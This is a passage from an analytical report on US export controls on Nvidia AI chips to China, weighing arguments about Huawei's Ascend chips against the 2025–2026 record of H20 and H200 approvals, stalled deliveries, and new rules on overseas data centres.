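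The last condition is the hardest to reconcile with the aim of hurting Huawei. Heim mainly asked for a limit on the number of chips, and the January 2026 rule set one. A low limit reduces the computing power China gains, but also the number of Ascends that Nvidia can replace. In the model above, Huawei loses nothing until Nvidia's sales are large enough to end the shortage.

The chip must also be weak enough. Trump suggested selling a version of Blackwell with its performance cut by 30% to 50%. Heim replied that AI chips improve so quickly that even a cut of 15% to 50% would leave Blackwell two or three times as good as Huawei's chips. He thought a genuinely inferior chip would have to be several generations old and perhaps seven times worse. He preferred renting computing power to Chinese companies through American cloud services, because the United States could cut off access later. The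 November 2026 rule has since made such rentals harder for large customers.

Rhodium Group also points out that allowing better Nvidia chips whenever Huawei catches up would create a perverse incentive, because Beijing would get both stronger domestic chips and looser American limits by supporting Huawei. Even an announcement could loosen the limits if American officials base them on what Huawei says it will build.

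### Would Huawei have made the plan without the controls?

Supporters of sales can cite the roadmap at every step of their argument. The promise of better Ascends makes it safer for customers to move their software, and the planned chips give Huawei a way to use the revenue from a protected market. RealClearMarkets' *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (2025), an opinion article published three weeks after Huawei's announcement, describes the roadmap as a plan for cheap computing clusters tied to China's open-source software. It concludes that restrictions have accelerated China's independence.

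Opponents of the sales cite the same roadmap to argue that Huawei is still short of good chips, so each import adds to China's computing power. McGuire attributes the roadmap's low specifications to the controls on chipmaking machines. The roadmap also gives a release date for the Ascend 960, when people who favour selling older Nvidia chips will have to decide whether the H200 is still one step ahead of Huawei's chips.

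The opinion article and McGuire could both be right, because they attribute the roadmap to different controls. A ban on Nvidia's chips may have brought Huawei customers while limits on chipmaking machines made Huawei's chips worse. The narrower question for Nvidia's sales is whether Huawei would invest less from now on if Nvidia could sell more in China while the controls on machines and memory stayed in place.

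Huawei was making AI chips well before the United States banned sales of Nvidia's. It launched the first Ascend 910, made by TSMC on a 7-nanometre process, in mid-2019, and Nvidia did not sell a 7-nanometre AI chip until 2020, according to Allen. He thinks the 2020 rules that cut Huawei off from TSMC set Huawei back. ITIF (2025) sees the same episode as evidence that the controls sped up China's progress, because Huawei moved production to the mainland and had the 910B by 2022. That conclusion is doubtful, because TSMC also made large numbers of 910B dies that reached Huawei through an intermediary.

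ITIF's longer *Backfire* report credits the controls with making Huawei more innovative, but also describes years of preparation. Huawei had warning of trouble from 2012, when a US congressional committee published a critical report on the company. Its spending on research and development more than tripled between 2013 and 2020, and the day after the restrictions of May 2019, the head of its chip division told staff they had been building a "spare tire". Spending grew more slowly afterwards. ITIF emphasises that spending rose as a share of revenue, but that share can also rise because revenue falls. The 17,000 research staff Huawei added between 2019 and 2024 are better evidence that it increased its effort.

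Early preparation can itself be a response to American policy. Allen describes how YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, assigned more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to removing American technology in 2019, before any significant controls applied to it. The company feared future restrictions. This fear makes it misleading to compare China before and after the controls, because companies began responding before the controls took effect. It also suggests that allowing Nvidia's sales again would not restore the old dependence, since Chinese companies would still expect another ban.

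In 2026, Huawei's Eric Xu thanked the United States for its pressure and said that without that pressure "we wouldn't have done something like this". He was talking about a chip architecture called LogicFolding, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*. His remark doesn't settle whether US sales slow Chinese self-sufficiency, because it wasn't about the Ascend roadmap and Huawei has an obvious interest in telling Americans that the controls have failed.

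Huawei published the roadmap when the US and Chinese governments were both restricting Nvidia's sales and Beijing was subsidising chip production. Nobody can compare it with the plan Huawei would have made if its customers had been free to buy from Nvidia. In *Back & Forth 5*, a debate published by CSIS, the finance professor Macchiavelli criticises export controls but acknowledges that there is "little to no empirical evidence" of how much they speed up Chinese innovation. His opponents, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman, agree that the right comparison is with the progress China would have made without controls, and they believe the controls have given the United States more time.

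### What each argument predicts

Changes in Nvidia's access to China test these arguments better than Huawei's roadmap does. The table shows what should happen under each argument if the United States allows large sales of a useful Nvidia chip. The column on Ascend sales best distinguishes them, because Huawei should lose sales under the revenue argument but almost none under the shortage argument. If Beijing stops companies from buying the chip, the revenue and software arguments will remain untested, although their supporters will have been wrong to expect that Nvidia could win back the market.

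| Argument | Chinese purchases from Nvidia | Ascend sales | Software adoption | Domestic investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales take revenue from Huawei (Sacks, Krishnan) | High | Fall, or grow more slowly | CANN grows slowly because there are fewer Ascends | Huawei and its suppliers cut or delay spending |
| Developers stay on CUDA (Lutnick, Huang) | High, with repeat orders for newer chips | Weaken over time as customers avoid switching | CUDA stays dominant and CANN matures slowly | Less money goes into Chinese AI software |
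| A ban protects Huawei (Huang) | High, once the ban ends | Fall from the level reached under the ban | Some developers return to CUDA | Growth slows once Nvidia returns |
| Beijing guarantees demand (Allen) | Only as high as Beijing permits | Keep growing | CANN spreads under official pressure | Keeps growing |
| Huawei sells all it can make (Heim, McGuire) | High, if Beijing permits | Almost unchanged | CANN grows with the supply of Ascends, alongside CUDA | Almost unchanged |
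| Machines and memory limit Huawei (Allen, Heim, McGuire) | No clear prediction | Rise only as fast as factories and memory allow | CANN grows with the supply of Ascends | Concentrates on machines and memory |
| Sell older chips, keep the newest (Sacks, Lutnick) | High while the chip on offer beats the best Ascend | Weak among customers free to choose | Most developers stay on CUDA | Slows, unless Beijing makes up the difference |

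## What happened when sales were blocked, allowed and halted

None of these predictions has had a fair test, because few of the Nvidia chips that the US government approved for sale to China reached buyers there. Between April 2025 and December 2026, sometimes the US government held the chips back and sometimes the Chinese government did, and in late 2026 both did.

| Period | What the governments did | Known sales and deliveries |
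|---|---|---|
| April to July 2025 | Washington stops sales of the H20 | H20 sales to China cease |
| July to December 2025 | Washington agrees to license the H20, and Beijing discourages companies from buying it | Nvidia leaves China out of its data-centre forecasts |
| December 2025 to July 2026 | Washington approves the H200, and Beijing alternates between permission and delay | "Very few" H200s by mid-July |
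| August to October 2026 | Beijing admits some H200s case by case | About 10,000 each for several companies, and $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to 25 October |
| November and December 2026 | Washington restricts rentals abroad, and Beijing withholds approval for large imports | Nvidia stops shipping |

### The H20 in 2025

When the administration reversed its H20 ban in July 2025, Nvidia said US officials had assured it of prompt licences, Wccftech reported. Moolenaar objected that the chip had played a significant role in the rise of Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek. If he was right, those companies should have wanted more H20s.

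But the reopening brought Nvidia little business. China shunned the H20 that year, according to Transport Topics, and by December Nvidia had removed Chinese data-centre sales from its forecasts.

The episode is weak evidence about how China would treat a better chip. The H20 is much less powerful than Huawei's 910C, so Beijing gave up relatively little by discouraging purchases, whereas the H200 was harder to refuse.

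### The H200 from December 2025 to July 2026

Trump said on 8 December that Xi Jinping had responded positively to the idea of H200 sales. Four days later David Sacks told Bloomberg, "They're rejecting our chips." Sacks was relying on a news article he did not identify, and Beijing had not publicly accepted or refused the H200. BIS did not issue its rule for another month, so his remark was closer to a forecast than a report of lost sales.

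Later that month Nvidia told Chinese customers that it hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, citing Reuters. In January Beijing stopped shipments after Washington had cleared them. On 28 January it let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy a total of more than 400,000 of the chips, according to Edwards (2026), in *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips*. The permission came while Huang was visiting China, and other companies were waiting for approval, according to a Reuters story carried by LexisNexis.

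By mid-May none of those chips had arrived. Quartz (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each and had approved distributors including Lenovo and Foxconn. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* attributes the delay to Beijing, which had told technology companies to pause their orders. China's cabinet, the State Council, was also reviewing supply-chain security to reduce dependence on American chips.

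Export records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November show the scale of the unused permissions. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies applied to send China more than 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and BIS approved 879,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The applications suggest strong demand, though exporters may have asked for more than they expected to sell.

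The records count approvals, not deliveries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that BIS dated the tables 11 May and marked the transactions "Approved, not shipped". McGuire missed this distinction when he called it astonishing that over 30% of the chips "sent to China" had gone to companies the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. His percentage is correct for approvals, since Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD account for 272,000 of the 879,000 chips, or 31%. But most of those chips had not shipped when BIS compiled the tables.

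Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the same committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He also called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Kessler had a reason to play down the sales, because he was facing lawmakers who disliked them. But Nvidia's accounts support his claim, since H200s for customers based in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July.

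### The first deliveries and the Hong Kong stockpile

In August, ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). Each batch had about as much processing power as 20,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s. Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained a similar number of H200s.

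Beijing gave its permission on the condition that companies keep most of their American-licensed allowance, up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* reports that Beijing wanted the hardware in Hong Kong. The city lacks the electricity to run it, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

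Nvidia's sales to China nevertheless rose sharply. Reuters reported that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. That quarter's sales roughly matched a December 2025 estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the H200 could earn Nvidia $10 billion a year in China, or $2.5 billion a quarter, if Beijing accepted it.

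Nvidia did not announce how many chips the $2.4 billion bought. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, the money would have bought 96,000 H200s, equal to about 11% of the processing power in Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. That many chips would have been useful to the companies that received them, but too few to show how large sales would affect Huawei.

In early November two unnamed sources told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports despite demand from technology companies, according to the story, which AsiaOne ran as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If the 600,000 figure is right, the stockpile has about two-thirds as much processing power as all the Ascends Huawei will make in 2026.

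The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Kessler said in July that only a very small quantity had reached the mainland or Hong Kong, so nearly all of the chips would have had to arrive in under four months. The quarter's $2.4 billion would work out to $4,000 per chip, which is implausibly cheap. Nvidia may not have counted most of the chips as sales yet, or the sources may have overstated the stockpile. A stockpile that large would also have accounted for nearly all the Nvidia chips BIS had approved by May. At least 225,000 of the 879,000 approved chips were AMD's, which leaves at most 654,000 for Nvidia.

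Prices are better evidence that Chinese buyers wanted the chips. On 21 October a university's procurement result listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,000, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Later that month, a mainland Chinese quote for an eight-H200 server was about three times the price a year earlier. Huawei was reportedly quoting about $37,000 for a 950DT card, which has half the H200's processing power, so the two chips cost roughly the same per unit of TPP. One small purchase and one quote cannot establish a market price, but they do not suggest that customers had lost interest in Nvidia.

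### Nvidia's halt

On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. It had no current plans for further shipments and left them out of its forecast for the next quarter. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Jensen Huang, the most prominent advocate of the sales, had resigned five days earlier. BIS had announced its new rule on overseas data centres the day before the call, and federal investigators were examining whether Nvidia's customers had illegally passed chips on to China. The board also created a committee on national security and export controls. Its chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*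 (2026).

The board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump intervened (Nash, 2026, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*). The halt was still in place in early December. Nvidia may have stopped because Beijing would not admit the chips, because of political pressure at home, or both. Neither reason involves Huawei winning Nvidia's customers, so the collapse in sales after October is poor evidence of Huawei's strength.

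### The rule on overseas data centres

The November rule requires licences for chips going to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. It may affect China's computing power more than the H200 sales did. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, an advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, as quoted by Kok and colleagues. The rule will not affect all of that supply, since BIS can grant licences and smaller customers are under the threshold.

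Before BIS announced the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected Chinese companies to be able to rent computing power abroad equivalent to about one million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. The first figure is higher than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's whole output for 2026, and the expected increase of 1.8 million in 2027 is about twice that output.

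The effects began within days. Tencent said that reduced access could slow development of a future generation of its Hunyuan model, and its president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November, "It sets everyone back in China." Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said a day later that the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding data centres. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance. A Maybank analyst, Benjamin Ho, said that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia.

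Lau and Wu had little to gain by exaggerating the damage, because they were speaking to their own investors. Their warnings are evidence against the view that Ascends can already replace Nvidia's chips. If Huawei could supply enough suitable chips, losing access to rented Nvidia ones would be inconvenient but would not be a reason to delay a model.

Ho expects the largest companies, which invested early in domestic data centres, to cope best. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax may have to rent from their rivals. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (Global Times, 2026) quotes Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, who thinks the H20s and H200s already in China can sustain current operations for six to twelve months. Chen says domestic chips can handle many inference tasks, but training the next flagship models is much harder because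 thousands of chips must work together reliably for months. *Global Times* is a Chinese state newspaper and has reason to stress resilience, which makes the admission about training more credible. If Chen is right about the timing, the rule's full effect will appear only in 2027.

### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress is now close to limiting which chip sales the administration can allow. In July lawmakers moved to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported them for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, but both chambers still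 have to pass the defence bill, which leaders expected to publish within days.

Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the provisions:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also has language on Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad.
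- Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips that leave the country.
- The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to align their rules on chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML and other toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China.

The package would not ban the H200, but it would put Trump's refusal to sell Blackwell into law. If the bill becomes law around the end of 2026, the Blackwell ban will last until at least mid-2028, and Huawei plans to release both versions of the Ascend 960 before then. Officials who wanted to raise the limit as Huawei improves could not respond to those chips by allowing Blackwell sales.

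Nvidia has already begun to adapt. On 30 November it said that non-US cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. A year earlier, with White House support, it had lobbied to remove a different chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill.

### Why Beijing held the chips back

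Sacks thought China was refusing the H200 to "prop up and subsidize Huawei". The Chinese government was considering up to $70 billion in incentives for its chip industry at the time, and has urged companies to use domestic chips. But Huawei could not make enough Ascends in 2026 to meet demand even with Nvidia almost absent, so it did not need protection to sell that year's output. Protection makes more sense for later years, when Huawei expects to have more chips to sell and will want developers who already use its software. The condition that most H200s stay outside the mainland fits this account, since it largely reserves mainland data centres for Chinese hardware.

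Chinese commentators put more weight on distrust of American supply. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a research academy under China's commerce ministry, told *Global Times* that Washington eases restrictions "for a while, then revokes the licenses". Washington's reversals since April 2025 support his claim. Abdullahi adds in *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* that Beijing had to accept the American licence terms and the unusual routing of the chips through the United States.

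Distrust alone does not explain the refusals, however. A buyer who expects to lose a supplier may buy as much as possible beforehand, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. Beijing could have let the H200s in and told companies to keep preparing for Ascend. It must have feared that the imports would weaken those preparations, so protecting domestic suppliers is still part of the explanation.

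A third possibility is that Beijing was bargaining. Trump approved the H200 after a summit with Xi, and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of turning export controls into a bargaining chip. Beijing could do the same with import permits, granting them when it wanted goodwill and withholding them when it wanted concessions, such as the looser controls on memory it had requested. Beijing's approval during Huang's visit in January fits this pattern. But the tactic would work only on Americans who wanted the sales, and not on McGuire or Moolenaar, who would welcome a Chinese refusal.

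The August deliveries suggest that officials were rationing the chips rather than rejecting them. They gave the largest companies enough to ease a shortage while keeping most demand for Chinese suppliers. Rationing could serve all three purposes, and the timing of the permits does not show which mattered most. It also does not show that Beijing thinks Ascends are as good as H200s, since a government may accept worse chips for several years if it cares enough about making its own.

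### Market shares

Huang claimed that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero, while Wang estimated that the company had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. The figures appear to conflict because they differ in date and definition. Huang's 95% describes Nvidia's position before the export controls, and his zero describes its prospects for new sales of advanced chips after Washington and Beijing had both intervened. Wang's figure covers all of 2025, including the months before the H20 ban. Market share can also be measured in chips, revenue or computing power, and these measures can differ widely when one company's chips are much more powerful than another's.

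If Nvidia did have 55% in 2025, Huawei cannot have been ahead by the same measure, because it shared the remaining 45% with AMD, Cambricon and everyone else.

Huawei probably moved ahead of Nvidia in 2026. It expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue for the year, or $3 billion a quarter on average. Nvidia's best quarter brought in $2.4 billion, but its licensed sales were tiny in the quarter before and stopped soon afterwards. Over the year, Huawei therefore seems to have earned several times as much as Nvidia from AI chips sold openly in China. This comparison excludes smuggled Nvidia chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rented chips alone provide more computing power than Huawei's annual output, so Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia even though it has lost most of its direct sales in China.

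### Which predictions fit the record

Allen's prediction that Chinese companies would buy only as much from Nvidia as Beijing permitted has been the most accurate. Exporters applied to send millions of chips, BIS approved hundreds of thousands, and Chinese officials let in far fewer. Chinese customers wanted the H200, but their government made the final decision, as Rhodium Group had warned in July 2025. Sacks and Lutnick had assumed that a good enough American chip would win customers back.

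The record also fits Heim and McGuire's view that Huawei sells everything it can make. Around the time the first H200s arrived, Huawei sharply raised its quoted price for the 950DT, and buyers still faced long waits in November. If the imports had been taking its customers, Huawei should have found it harder to raise prices. This is weak evidence, because the imports were small and rising memory costs also pushed prices up.

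Huang's prediction that a ban would protect Huawei is harder to judge. As he would expect, Huawei's AI chip revenue was on course to grow about 60% in 2026 while Nvidia was largely shut out, but Beijing's support and a larger supply of memory could have produced the same growth. Washington had offered licences for most of the year, so Huawei's protection in 2026 came mainly from Beijing. Ending the American ban therefore could not, by itself, have exposed Huawei to the competition Huang wanted.

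The arguments about revenue and software remain untested, because a few months of modest deliveries were not enough to cost Huawei much revenue or keep developers on CUDA. The record is, however, evidence against the assumption that Washington could bring about large sales by approving them.

Comparisons are difficult because the policy changes overlapped. In the second half of 2025, Washington was easing its limits while Beijing was discouraging purchases. Within a few weeks in November 2026, Washington restricted rentals and Nvidia stopped shipping, while Beijing was holding back imports. If Chinese companies buy more Ascends in 2027, observers will not be able to say with confidence which of these decisions caused the increase. Huawei's output was also changing, as the 950 replaced the 910C and memory ran short.

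The 600,000 chips reportedly in Hong Kong could provide a better test if Beijing let them in while American policy stayed the same. Cancelled Ascend orders and lower prices from Huawei would then support Sacks's argument, while slightly shorter waiting lists and steady sales would support Heim and McGuire's.
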